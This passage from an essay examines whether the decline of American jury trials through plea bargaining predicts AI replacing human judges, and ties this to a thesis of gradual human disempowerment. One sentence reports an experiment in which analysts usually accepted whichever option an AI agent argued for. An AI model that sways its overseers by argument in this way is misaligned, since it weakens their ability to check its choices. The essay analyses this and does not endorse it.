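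Finally, human decisions can slow the use of state power and let the law develop. Huq takes these benefits seriously but thinks individuals cannot secure them by asserting their rights one at a time. He cites half a century of criminal procedure, in which the state found other ways to get what defendants' rights denied it, and the history of plea bargaining supports him.

Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that has sound training data, performs well and respects due process, privacy and equality. In the exam-grade example in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, a student would complain that the algorithm was systematically faulty instead of arguing that it had given her the wrong grade.

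Adam-Prassl (2026) shares Huq's doubts about the present law but wants a different remedy. *The Right to a Human Decision* concludes that the European version of the right has "failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, and calls for legal mechanisms that support human agency without relying only on a person in the loop. Yuval Shany, whom CCR Voices quotes, thinks the right fits well among existing human rights because it rests on similar values, including due process, equality and dignity. This suggests that Huq's test may be too strict. Huq rejects each justification because it cannot support a general right alone, but several might support one together, at least for serious decisions.

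Huq's limits on machines are also dated. He based them on what the technology could do in 2020, when he thought machines could not make moral judgments. In some experiments, language models now apply legal rules more reliably than judges. This does not show that they can make moral judgments well, but anyone who wants to keep human judges needs a reason that would still hold if machines improved.

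Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that people who judge should be open to judgment themselves. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, their reasoning is that a machine cannot experience punishment as a person does, and that being vulnerable to punishment helps a judge take the decision seriously. This is a strong argument for having people decide who goes to prison, but a weaker one for having them decide a £10,000 dispute between two companies, where most litigants would probably care more about getting a correct answer soon.

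Huq's alternative, a right to a well-calibrated machine, could become as hard to use as a right to a jury unless a public body with access to the system enforced it. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer to contest one decision could not pay experts to examine a model's training data either.

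## What a seldom-used right still protects

A right to a judge or jury can be worth having even if hardly anyone uses it, because the possibility of a trial affects what the other side offers. A landlord who knows that his tenant could sue may return her deposit without a lawsuit. If this works well enough, trials could become very rare without much loss, and so could human rulings in a system where machines decide most cases. This is the best objection to the claim that the loss matters, which is the first half of the fifth premise.

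### The shadow of trial

The idea that a seldom-used right still protects people comes from research on divorce. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, estimated that fewer than a tenth of American divorces involved a dispute that a court had to decide. Judges usually approved whatever the couple had agreed, and in Connecticut the average hearing for an uncontested divorce took four minutes. But the law influenced the agreement, because it determined what each spouse would get without one.

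If a court would always give the mother custody and let the father see the children two weekends a month, neither parent would accept a settlement worse than that. The father might still offer money for more time with the children, and both parents might prefer that to the court's order. Mnookin and Kornhauser call what each side would get in court its "bargaining chips". The shadow of trial is the influence of expected verdicts on cases that never reach trial.

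The law affects how people settle out of court only if they know roughly what a court would do. A woman who doesn't know she can claim part of her husband's pension, for example, will not bargain over it. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which draws on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced people, suggests that the law's effect depends partly on how people use lawyers and whom they can ask for information.

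Bibas (2004) explains in *Plea Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial* that if plea bargains reflected likely trial outcomes, defendants with weak cases against them would get better offers, so police and prosecutors would have a reason to leave such cases alone. Rules that punish illegal searches at trial would also discourage them in cases that end in a plea. Courts would not need separate safeguards for guilty pleas, because each plea would already reflect the safeguards of a trial.

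Bibas argues that many plea bargains do not match the sentence a defendant could expect from a trial. Suppose a drug charge carries ten years in prison and the next charge down carries five. One defendant has an 80 percent chance of conviction and another has a 70 percent chance, so their expected sentences at trial are eight and seven years. If the prosecutor can offer only the lesser charge, both get five years in a plea deal, and the second defendant gains nothing from the weaker evidence against him.

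Federal sentencing rules had a similar effect. When Bibas wrote, defendants in serious cases got about 35 percent off their sentences for pleading guilty, regardless of the evidence. By his rough calculation, a defense with less than a 35 percent chance of success didn't change the deal. If an illegal search gives a defendant a one-in-five chance of acquittal but doesn't change his sentence, the police lose nothing by searching illegally.

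Jail before trial can affect the decision to plead guilty more than the likely verdict does, especially when it lasts longer than the usual sentence for the charge. Lawyers' workloads and pay also affect the deals they recommend. Innocent defendants are easier for a prosecutor to bluff, because they may not know what evidence exists about a crime they did not witness.

Expected verdicts still have some influence on plea bargains. *An Explicit Test of Plea Bargaining in the "Shadow of the Trial"* asked prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges about a hypothetical case. The pleas that prosecutors and defense lawyers would accept were reasonably consistent with the theory that bargains reflect expected trial outcomes, but judges' answers were not. This is good evidence that lawyers think about trials when they bargain, but weaker evidence about what defendants get, because a hypothetical case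 leaves out the pressure on a defendant who is in jail.

The threat of a trial can also help the prosecutor more than the defendant. In a divorce, the right to go to court helps whoever has the better claim. But Paul Hayes, the man with the forged check, risked a life sentence by going to trial, so his right to a jury gave him very little to bargain with. *Designing Plea Bargaining from the Ground Up* (Bibas, 2016) concludes that plea bargaining needs its own safeguards now that it has all but replaced juries.

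### What fades as verdicts become scarce

Trial outcomes also get harder to predict as trials become rarer. Suppose juries in a county convict in 60 of 100 similar cases. A lawyer can be fairly confident that the underlying conviction rate is between 50 and 70 percent. If they convict in three of only five cases, the rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The few cases that reach trial are probably unusual as well, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

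This loss may be smaller than the arithmetic suggests, because lawyers were never very good at predicting juries. Bibas cites earlier work by Galanter, which found that they predicted civil verdicts poorly and that juries' signals were "indistinct and distorted".

The loss of public scrutiny is more serious. At a trial, a defense lawyer can ask a police officer how he saw a gun in the dark, and the officer has to answer under oath in front of strangers. If the defendant takes an early plea deal, probably nobody will ask. Galanter and Frozena call the trial "a site of deep accountability", where people cannot rely on the allowances they usually make for each other. Civil trials also expose officials' conduct. In 2010 about a third of federal civil trials were civil rights cases, which include many claims against police and other officials.

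Courts also make less new law when cases end in bargains. A settlement produces no ruling that later courts can follow, and defendants who plead guilty usually give up most grounds for appeal. Judges can still develop the law when they dismiss cases or grant summary judgment, and disputes over plea bargaining produced *Frye* and *Lafler*. Courts mainly lose chances to rule on questions that arise only at trial, such as what evidence jurors may hear.

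Finally, lawyers and judges get less practice at trials. Galanter and Frozena report that the average federal judge went from about forty trials a year to about ten. In Massachusetts, the average trial judge saw 94 civil jury verdicts in 1925 and seven in 2000. Lawyers who have seldom tried a case find trials riskier and avoid them, which leaves the next generation with even less experience. A defendant's threat to go to trial is weaker if the prosecutor knows that the defense lawyer has never tried a case.

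### When a human appeal disciplines a machine

If machines decided most cases, a right to appeal to a person could serve the purpose that the right to trial serves now. The lack of information would be much less of a problem if courts let both sides run their dispute through the model, because they could learn the likely ruling before anyone filed a lawsuit. But they would then bargain based on the ruling they expected from the machine, and a human judge would influence the bargain only if an appeal were a realistic possibility.

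An appeal cannot frighten a machine, so any discipline has to work on the organization that runs it. Suppose a benefits agency saves G each time its system wrongly refuses someone. A share a of those people appeal, a share s of the appeals succeed, and each defeat costs the agency L. If the agency cared only about money, appeals would give it a reason to prevent these errors only when

a × s × L > G

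If each wrongful refusal saves an agency $3,000, and 2 percent of the people affected appeal and half of those win, each defeat would have to cost the agency $300,000 to cancel out the savings. Paying the benefit late, plus some legal fees, would cost far less.

More people would appeal if appeals were cheap and had a real chance of succeeding. They would not have a real chance if the reviewer read only the machine's summary of the file and nearly always agreed with it.

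The most effective change would be to apply each successful appeal to everyone with the same problem. If one error harmed 300 people, about three would win their appeals at the rates above. If the first win obliged the agency to pay all 300, the agency would lose everything it had saved through the error. Australia's Robodebt scheme had no such rule, so successful appeals did not help anyone else.

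A model trained on past judgments picks up patterns in how judges decided. This creates a further problem if judges sign the model's drafts, because the next model will learn partly from those drafts, which the records attribute to judges.

Suppose human judges would side with tenants in 50 percent of a certain kind of dispute. Each new model's drafts favor tenants 5 percentage points less often than the rulings it was trained on, and judges who review the drafts correct only a fifth of the gap between the drafts and their own view. The first model's drafts favor tenants 45 percent of the time, and the signed rulings do so 46 percent of the time. The second model is trained on those rulings, and its drafts favor tenants 41 percent of the time. If this continues, the share of rulings for tenants settles at 30 percent. If judges corrected four-fifths of the gap, it would settle at about 49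 percent.

This example is deliberately simple. Language models also learn from statutes, textbooks and older cases, and a developer who noticed the drift could correct it. But to notice it, the developer would need recent rulings that people reached without seeing a draft. A litigant who appealed would also struggle to prove that anything was wrong, since the draft would agree with most recent precedents.

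### Two accounts of what people add

So far, the case for human adjudicators has been that they help keep a system accurate and honest. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson give a reason that would apply even if machines were more accurate. They argue that people who judge should be open to judgment themselves, a principle they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbor of assault could one day be the defendant, with the neighbor on the jury. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson see this as part of what it means for citizens to govern each other as equals.

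In practice, roles are not always easy to reverse. A federal judge with a secure job and a paid-off house is unlikely ever to face eviction. Where the rules settle a case, role-reversibility may matter less, because citizens elect the legislators who write the rules and have to live under them whoever applies them. That argument is weaker where a law requires deciding whether someone acted "reasonably", because whoever applies the law then has to make part of the moral judgment. Role-reversibility also requires the judge to weigh the case. If a judge approves a machine's draft without doing so, the machine has made the judgment, even though the judge is the one who could be judged in turn.

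Re and Solow-Niederman's *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* offers a different account, based on two kinds of justice that courts have always mixed. Equitable justice means using moral discretion to fit a decision to the particular case, as when a judge shortens a thief's sentence because he stole to feed his children. Codified justice means applying standard rules in the same way to everyone, as when a judge looks up the sentence in a table.

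Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI will change which kind of justice people want. Machines make codified justice cheap, which gives courts a reason to use more of it. Judges may look arbitrary once people can compare them with a consistent machine. Legislators might also rewrite laws so that machines can apply them more easily. Some American murder laws, for example, refer to a killer's "malignant heart", which calls for a moral judgment. If software could not apply that phrase well, legislators could replace it with something easier to measure, leaving less for human judges to do. Razmetaeva (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the end of justice*, also argues that AI is changing how people understand justice.

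Jotwell's review of the paper compares this with video refereeing in soccer. Video generally settles whether the ball crossed the goal line, but it is only advisory on penalties and ejections, where the referee traditionally has some freedom to decide what would be fair. The reviewer worries that video will make these decisions more mechanical too, but thinks it is too soon to tell whether that would be bad for the game.

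Part of this 2019 prediction is out of date. Re and Solow-Niederman expected machines to neglect things like remorse, which are hard to record as data, but a language model can read a defendant's letter of apology. Still, GPT-4o followed precedent in *Judge AI* even when the defendant was sympathetic, which looks a lot like codified justice. A developer could train a more merciful model, but then somebody would have set the amount of mercy for thousands of cases at once.

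Codified justice may also be slower to recognize new wrongs. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) argues that one aim of modern law is to help people see moral problems they had overlooked, and that AI threatens this. American courts, for instance, began to treat sexual harassment at work as discrimination only in the 1970s, after some judges had dismissed such claims. A model trained on rulings up to 1970 would probably have kept dismissing them. Many human judges were slow too, but different judges heard the same argument, and some eventually accepted it.

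### Volokh's persuasion test

The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), thinks none of this should rule out an AI judge. He would evaluate the results rather than the process. He considers a program that diagnoses illness reliably good enough to use, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, and sees no reason to treat judging differently.

Volokh's test is a blind competition in which a program and perhaps ten average human judges write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program is good enough if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the human ones. Volokh uses persuasion because lawyers often disagree about which answer is correct. He would test fact-finding separately, using recorded testimony from cases where evidence withheld from the contestants proves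 what happened.

Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. A program would first draft opinions for human judges, and it would become a judge only if they almost never had to revise its drafts. He compares this to a law firm promoting an associate to partner. He accepts that AI judges would probably require constitutional changes, and he takes seriously the risk that lawyers would hack the program or find odd inputs that make it rule for them.

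The comparison is with ordinary judges, who have plenty of faults. Volokh mentions prejudice about race, sex and class, favors for lawyers who gave to a judge's election campaign, and a weakness for good-looking people. Judges can also disagree about what matters. Mnookin and Kornhauser cite a study of 1,300 cases in a Florida county, which found that individual judges were quite predictable on alimony and child support but had little consistency with one another. A divorced parent's award could therefore depend heavily on which judge got the case.

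This is a strong argument against anyone who compares AI with an ideal judge. But persuasion is a weaker test when both sides have a good case. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment usually accepted whichever of two defensible choices the AI agent argued for. A program that picked winners by coin flip and defended them well might therefore pass Volokh's test in close cases. Volokh proposes a program that would instead draft an opinion for each possible outcome and choose the most persuasive, but the test could not distinguish the two programs unless it also measured whether they decided similar cases alike.

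The test also needs experienced human judges to run it. Volokh relies on panelists with decades of practice at resisting skilled advocates. If AI replaced most trial judges, each generation would have fewer such people, and courts would find it harder to check whether a new model was as good as the last.

### Which functions need a person

Machines could still do much of what people want from courts. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists several procedural rights, including the rights to be heard, to an impartial and reasonable decision, and to have one's case considered on its merits. It argues that automation threatens the rationale for three of the rights it lists. An accurate machine could plausibly decide cases impartially and reasonably on the merits, perhaps better than a tired judge. It could also give reasons and make rulings more predictable, which would help people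 settle fairly.

A machine could improve the scrutiny of police by comparing every arrest report with the officer's body-camera footage, whereas trials now test the evidence against very few defendants. But somebody outside the police would have to order the comparison and act on the results.

Other functions depend on a person deciding, including role-reversibility, which requires it by definition, and a jury's power to refuse to convict. American jurors can acquit a defendant even when the evidence and the law point to guilt, and nobody can punish them for it or make them explain. Juries have abused this power, most notoriously when white juries in the South acquitted white men who had killed Black people. But the power also means that a government cannot imprison someone for a serious crime after a trial unless a group of citizens agrees. If a model made the decision, whoever controlled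 the model could change its answers in every court with one update.

These functions also differ in how often people need to use the right. Lawyers could learn a good deal about juries from a modest number of trials, especially if courts chose the cases at random, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have proposed a trial lottery. Maintaining trial skills takes more trials, since every judge and trial lawyer has to practice regularly. The power to refuse requires the most frequent use, because a jury in one case does not protect a defendant in another who finds it too risky to ask for one.

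## Whether the decline of juries tells us about human judgment in general

Jurors are only one kind of adjudicator, but the argument's conclusion is about all adjudicators. Someone could accept the whole account of the jury's decline and still doubt that the role of judges will decline too, or that either change has much to do with who controls a country.

### What makes a historical analogy strong

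A historical analogy is strong if the later case shares the causes of the earlier one, rather than just resembling it. Trial by battle, like trial by jury, fell out of use while it was still lawful, but nothing like the trial penalty caused the decline of trial by battle, so anyone who had used it to predict the jury's decline would have been right by luck.

The table lists four causes of the decline of criminal jury trials and whether each applies to judges whom AI could replace.

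| Cause of the decline | Does it apply to judges and AI? |
|---|---|
| Trials took more time and money than guilty pleas | Yes, because judges' time is scarce |
| A guilty plea had the same legal force as a verdict | Yes, if a judge signs the machine's ruling |
| Prosecutors could threaten people who refused a plea | Mostly no, because a civil court can make people wait but cannot add years in prison |
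| Each plea freed the prosecutor to threaten someone else | Only if governments cut judges as cases leave |

Cost and legal form helped cause the decline of trials, and both carry over to AI replacing human judgment. Coercion mostly does not, which weakens the analogy with plea bargaining, since the fear of a longer sentence did much to make criminal trials rare. Civil trials are a closer match because they became about as rare even though nobody could threaten the parties with prison.

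England's magistrates provide a rough check on how much cost matters. They are unpaid volunteers who need no legal qualifications. They work quickly, without a jury, and still sit in the courts that finish more than nine-tenths of criminal cases. The survival of these cheap amateur judges suggests that juries did not decline simply because people lost faith in amateurs.

The decline of the jury shows that a constitutional right cannot by itself keep an institution in use. However strong the analogy, it is weak evidence of how often such declines happen, because anyone looking for a precedent for displacement will naturally pick an institution that declined. Elections are also slow and expensive, but Americans have not bargained them away, partly because the law forbids people to sell their votes. This suggests that the rights people can trade may be the most at risk.

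### The jury's work went to other people

When juries stopped deciding most criminal cases, the decisions passed to other people, chiefly prosecutors. A prosecutor now chooses the charge and the plea offer, a defense lawyer advises the client, and a judge accepts the plea and passes sentence. Because humans still make these decisions, the decline of juries cannot show that people would accept a decision no human had made. Evidence on that question has to come from surveys and experiments about AI itself, which have mostly found a modest preference for human judges.

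Defendants still lost protections when prosecutors took over decisions that juries used to make. Jurors hear both sides in public, don't depend on convictions for their careers, and must all agree. A prosecutor can choose a charge alone and in private, after reading little more than the police's account, and usually doesn't have to give reasons.

Prosecutors may also be easier to replace than jurors. The Sixth Amendment gives a defendant the right to a jury, but no comparable rule requires a prosecutor to read his file personally. Human judgment survived the decline of the jury, but much of it moved to prosecutors, where the law protects it least. If a prosecutor's office bought software that read police reports and proposed a charge and a plea offer for each suspect, and the staff accepted nearly every proposal, a defendant would find it hard to name the right he had lost. Such software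 could also influence far more federal convictions than an AI judge could, because nearly all of them come from guilty pleas.

### Whether judges would resist

Jurors had little reason to defend the jury, because they serve a few days for little pay and many are glad to go home. Judges, by contrast, hold office for years or for life, write many of the rules of procedure, and would decide any lawsuit over whether AI may replace them.

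Several senior judges oppose replacing human judges with AI. In June 2026 Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, called judging "an inherently human business", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He thinks that judges need to empathize with people's failings and that losers accept a ruling less readily if it seems to come from a machine. Peter Quinlan, an Australian chief justice, fears that law without conscious experience could become "inhuman", as Neilson (2026) reports in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*.

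Serving judges have also turned this view into policy. An October 2026 position statement from the judiciary of England and Wales allows AI to support court work but not to replace judges' decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

Other judges are keener on AI. Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking in Sydney in August 2026 as head of civil justice in England and Wales, told lawyers they had "no choice but wholeheartedly to embrace and adopt" it. He warned that courts would damage public confidence if they looked "protectionist or self-serving" (Neilson, 2026, *‘Work with the grain’*). He had already suggested that people might come to prefer AI to human judges for minor disputes (So, 2026, *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*).

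Vos opposes letting machines decide cases on their own without the parties' fully informed consent, according to Sinha (2026) in *UK judge says AI will decide cases but warns Australia*. This condition is sensible, but American defendants must also consent to giving up a jury, and nearly everyone convicted in federal court has done so.

Even if judges have the power to resist, they may not use it. In federal civil cases, trials before a judge alone declined even more than jury trials, and many judges encouraged the change. Judges kept their salaries and titles while spending less time in the courtroom. The Supreme Court strengthened the right to a jury but did not stop the decline of jury trials.

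Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, predicts that AI may lead to a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who supervise it (Hilborne 2026, in *Sales*). A government could also shrink the judiciary this way without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty as judges retired. The people who would otherwise have become judges could hardly organize against it, because they would not know that they would have been appointed.

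A backlog would test judges' resistance to AI more than any argument would. Suppose a judge can decide 500 cases a year, and AI-drafted claims raise the number of new cases to 750. After four years, 1,000 cases would be waiting, which is two years' work. She could still refuse all help from AI, but litigants would wait longer.

Some courts already face this kind of pressure. In *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Boughey (2026) writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts and tribunals. In Britain, the justice minister Sarah Sackman has said that the government cannot leave courts "stuck in the analogue age" while leading law firms use the latest AI (Rose 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*). In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge, describes his alarm at reading in March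 2026 that some judges were using a program called Learned Hand to help write rulings.

Courts can also respond to a backlog without delegating judgment to a machine. Sir Colin Birss, whom the government has chosen to succeed Vos, suggests a strict page limit for people who use AI to draft claims without a lawyer (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). This would save judges' time, but it would do little to reduce the number of claims, and only governments can pay for more judges.

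Judges could therefore probably block a law that openly replaced them. They are less likely to stop one another from signing drafts, since that helps them keep up with their work. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), Thomas Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that the claim to a decision by an answerable official belongs to the litigant, not to the judge. Whether to sign drafts without weighing the case should therefore not be the judges' choice alone, because a judge who does so gives away the litigant's claim.

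### People who get no human judgment now

In many debt lawsuits the defendant never responds and loses by default, so using AI in those cases would displace little human judgment. Suppose the judges in one court decide 1,000 contested cases a year, and another 9,000 end by default without anyone examining the evidence. The court then has AI check the evidence in those 9,000. Judges would still decide the same 1,000 cases, but their share of the decisions based on evidence would fall from all of them to a tenth. If the AI worked well, debtors would be better off.

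Growth in the number of cases lowered the federal civil trial rate before 1985. A fall in the share of decisions made by humans therefore does not prove that AI has displaced anyone. A better measure is the number of people who could once get a human decision at a bearable cost and no longer can.

However, AI that starts as an addition to human judgment can end up replacing it. A court that trusted AI with 9,000 debt cases would have the software and experience to try it on the other 1,000. Legislators might also see less need to pay for judges, or for lawyers to help debtors, once AI was checking every claim. These are reasons to watch where a court uses AI next, but poor reasons to deny AI review to someone who would otherwise lose part of her wages over a claim nobody had examined.

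### A substitute that keeps improving

Guilty pleas replaced trials largely because trials became longer and riskier, not because plea bargains became better. AI keeps getting better and cheaper, so it could replace human judgment faster than guilty pleas replaced trials.

The improving quality of machine rulings may matter more than their falling price. If a human ruling costs a court $1,000 and a machine ruling costs $100, the court saves $900 by switching. If the price of a machine ruling then falls to $1, the saving rises only to $999. Better machine rulings could have a larger effect because they weaken the case for paying a human.

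Smith's essay considers an official who receives advice from a machine that is reliably better than her own judgment. She has good reason to follow it each time, but if she does so throughout her career, in an institution that asks for reasons only when she disagrees, she may lose the ability to judge without it. Smith adds that urging people to think for themselves will not cure this dependence, because it came from a series of sound decisions rather than from cowardice. Defendants who plead guilty also make individually sound decisions, but their pleas weaken other defendants, whereas the official's deference weakens her own future judgment.

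AI could also replace human judgment more completely than plea bargaining has. A plea offer attracts defendants because the alternative is a trial, so the state has to keep some courtrooms, jurors and trial lawyers ready. A machine ruling doesn't depend on a human hearing being available, so in principle a court could keep issuing such rulings without any human judges.

A faster change might provoke more opposition, however. The criminal trial rate fell over about a century, and opponents had little to organize against in any single year. If AI took over most of a court's work in five years, judges and lawyers would notice.

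### Cases that may still need a person

Even with very good AI, there might be some cases that people should decide. Eric Alston (University of Wyoming law school) and William Lehr (MIT) describe three kinds of such cases in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). The examples here are not theirs.

- **Novel cases** arise when society or technology changes in a way the law did not anticipate. American courts, for instance, had to decide whether police need a warrant to get months of location records from a phone company.
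- **Imprecise cases** have settled facts but no clear legal answer. A driver glances at a crying child just before a crash, and the court has to decide whether that was careless.
- **Incommensurable cases** require a judge to weigh interests that have no common unit, such as a newspaper's freedom to publish and a defendant's chance of a fair trial.

Alston and Lehr argue that an algorithm can decide a case only if somebody has already fixed the values it will apply. In a hard case, the court has to settle those values. They think this will remain true however capable AI becomes, though they welcome its help with routine matters.

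This is difficult to defend as a claim about what AI can produce. A leading language model can set out both sides of the dispute over phone records, choose one, and give reasons that many lawyers would respect. Both the model and the judge learned their values beforehand, the judge from her upbringing and legal training.

The claim is much stronger if it is about authority. A judge who settles a new question decides one case under her own name, and other judges can disagree until a higher court or a legislature resolves the matter. If every court used the same model, its developer could settle the question for all of them, perhaps without realizing it. Alston and Lehr conclude that AI moves the political choices in judging into the design of the system rather than removing them. That objection would apply even to a model that reasoned better than any judge.

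Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, defends human judgment differently. He thinks people sense differences between situations without being able to name or explain them, and that AI systems are still "toys" compared with a brain. The comparison with toys is hard to reconcile with how well models now handle legal questions. People may well sense things they cannot explain, but these may include sympathy for a likable defendant, which seems to have swayed the judges in *Judge AI*. A losing party also cannot challenge a reason the judge cannot state.

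Alston and Lehr give a good reason to keep people in charge of hard cases, but not much reason to predict that courts will do so. Rose (2026) reports in *Susskind* that Richard Susskind, who has long written about technology and the law, argues that lawyers are wrong to expect the need for human judgment to protect them from AI. Hard cases might also be rare. If one case in fifty is hard, courts could follow Alston and Lehr's advice and people would still decide only about 2% of cases, roughly the share of federal criminal cases that now go to trial.

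Somebody would also have to notice which cases are hard. The first claims of sexual harassment at work probably looked routine to the judges who dismissed them. A program that sorted cases by how judges had decided earlier ones might have sent them all to the machine. Smith similarly warns that a system that prepares the record can determine which questions reach a judge before she has exercised any judgment. Reviewing the outcomes would not reveal the problem.

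### From courts to society

Human control of the American state survived the loss of most jury trials, which were one of several checks on the government. Voters still replace governments, most states elect at least some of their judges, and officials can still refuse orders.

Kulveit and colleagues' wider thesis holds only if states stop depending on people for much more than jury service. The United States came to need juries for very few convictions, but it still needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government now has to avoid antagonizing its soldiers and police too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. If AI systems did the policing, the fighting and most of the work, a government would have much less to fear from ignoring its citizens.

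Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on losses in different institutions reinforcing each other. They describe how a remedy for one loss could cause another. For example, if AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could afford to live, but those who used to fund the state would now depend on it, and it would have less reason to listen to them.

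The decline of the jury seems to have done little to weaken elections. Plea bargaining made convictions quicker to obtain, and many states take the vote away from people convicted of serious crimes. In 2024 about four million Americans could not vote because of such a conviction, but they were less than 2 percent of the potential electorate, and juries would have convicted many of them anyway.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who organize, strike or revolt when a technology harms them. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier workers. Jedlička also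 expects countries with different institutions to take different paths. He thinks fear of advanced AI could change its course before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

The history of plea bargaining supports his point about countries, since England limited the reward for pleading guilty while American prosecutors can offer much more. The history gives less support to his confidence in resistance, because plea bargaining's early opponents in the legal profession failed to stop it. Each defendant who took a deal had a reason to want it, so the opponents had no large group of injured people to support them.

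Resistance also depends on people knowing what they have lost. A weaver could see the machine that took his work, but a litigant may never learn that a model wrote the ruling against her. Jedlička's objection applies better to mass unemployment than to judges quietly leaving their decisions to models. He does not claim that resistance always succeeds, and he accepts that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived.

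Even a large loss of influence might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic means of restoring it. They accept that many reasonable decisions to delegate could together lead to this outcome, even while people kept their formal authority. But delegation does not permanently disempower people if they can still challenge decisions, replace the systems and change the rules.

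Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the influence people have now from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. They score each from 0 to 1, but offer no way to measure current influence. A society where people had little influence but could easily regain it could score 0.1 on current influence and 0.9 on the chance of avoiding permanent loss.

American juries decide few cases, but legislators could restore the jury's role by repealing mandatory minimum sentences, limiting what prosecutors offer for a plea and paying for more courtrooms. New jurors would need hardly any training. Legislators have had decades to make these changes and have not, so being able to restore an institution does not guarantee that anyone will. Human judges could be harder to restore than juries, because a country that had stopped training them would need years and experienced teachers to produce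 new ones.

The decline of juries therefore supports one part of the wider thesis by showing that people can lose a large part of their role in government through separate and mostly sensible choices, without anyone planning the result and while the law still guarantees the role. This happened in a rich democracy with a written constitution and independent courts, so it is good evidence that such protections may not be enough. It provides almost no evidence that states will stop needing people or that losses in different institutions will reinforce each other, and so far it counts slightly against the claim that such losses are permanent.

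## Measures to keep human decision in use

The constitutional right to a jury trial did not keep American juries in use, so a law that only gave everyone the right to a human judge would probably not keep judges deciding cases. Legislators have stronger tools, and how well those tools work is the best test of the claim that human decision-making is hard to restore once lost.

| What the measure changes | For jury trials | For machine rulings |
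|---|---|---|
| Price | Limit how much longer a sentence can be after a trial | Limit the extra fee and wait for a judge |
| Waiver | Ban plea bargains | Reserve some cases for judges, even if the parties would accept a machine |
| Volume | Send some guilty pleas to a jury at random | Have judges rehear some machine-decided cases at random |
| Capacity | Pay for more judges and courtrooms | Pay for more judges |
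| Conduct | Make prosecutors record their offers | Make judges disclose their use of AI and give their own reasons |

### Capping the price

If the law limits the discount for a guilty plea to a third, as it does in England, pleading guilty shortens a defendant's expected sentence only if his chance of conviction is above 67 percent. The man who faced two years for a plea and ten after a trial was offered an 80 percent discount, so accepting made sense if his chance of conviction was above 20 percent. It was 40 percent, so under the English limit he would have gone to trial.

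A legislature could bring his two sentences within the limit by cutting the trial sentence from ten years to three, or by raising the plea sentence from two years to almost seven. Raising the plea sentence would leave him worse off than he is now.

American prosecutors could also get around a limit on discounts by dropping charges in return for a plea. A limit tied to the plea offer would be harder to evade. Prosecutors would record every offer, and no sentence after a trial could be more than one and a half times the best offer, which is equivalent to a one-third discount. This rule would often shorten sentences, since the Connecticut study found that sentences after trial were on average 87 percent longer than the best offer. However, it would have to override mandatory minimums, and prosecutors might make less generous offers. It also would not make trials the usual way to decide a case,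 because most English defendants still plead guilty under a one-third limit.

The equivalent for a court with a machine track is a limit on how much more litigants pay and how much longer they wait for a judge. The claimant seeking £10,000 needed a 72 percent chance of winning to justify a two-year wait. With a six-month limit, she would need only 55 percent. But if 80 percent of cases went to the machine, the court could cut only a fifth of its judges and still meet the limit, assuming as before that the wait depends on the number of cases per judge. A finance ministry would therefore save only about a fifth of judges' salaries, rather than the four-fifths it might expect from the drop in cases.

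A time limit also needs a penalty. The Speedy Trial Act of 1974 requires federal criminal trials to start within 70 days, with many exceptions, and a defendant whose trial starts too late can have the charges dismissed. Federal criminal trials became rarer anyway, presumably because the Act did nothing about the longer sentences given to defendants convicted at trial than to those who pleaded guilty. In a civil case, dismissal would punish the claimant for the court's delay. It would make more sense to penalize the government, for example by making it pay for temporary judges whenever the wait passed six months.

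### Banning the bargain

Americans cannot legally sell their votes or agree to work for less than the minimum wage, partly because one person's bargain would weaken everyone else's position. The law could protect human decisions in the same way, by barring agreements to give them up.

*The Trial Lottery* (Brennan-Marquez, Brown and Henderson, 2021) mentions an 1889 ruling by the Illinois Supreme Court that a judge sitting without a jury had no power to try a felony. The rule lasted until 1930. Under it, felony defendants could not choose a judge instead of a jury, but they could still plead guilty and have no trial. By the 1920s, guilty pleas produced most convictions in most of the American cities that Raymond Moley examined. A ban on waiving a jury does little to preserve jury trials if defendants can still give them up by pleading guilty, which is the easiest way to do so.

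In 1975 Alaska's attorney general told the state's prosecutors to stop plea bargaining. A study for the Alaska Judicial Council found that trials became substantially more common, but they remained a small share of cases because most defendants kept pleading guilty without a deal. The courts kept functioning. But the state later relaxed the policy, and by the late 1980s prosecutors were widely bargaining over charges again.

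Alaska's reform measurably raised the trial rate. This suggests that the decline of trials is partly reversible, and that one official's instruction can start the reversal. Sustaining the reversal is harder, because a later official can withdraw the instruction and prosecutors have an ongoing reason to want it withdrawn.

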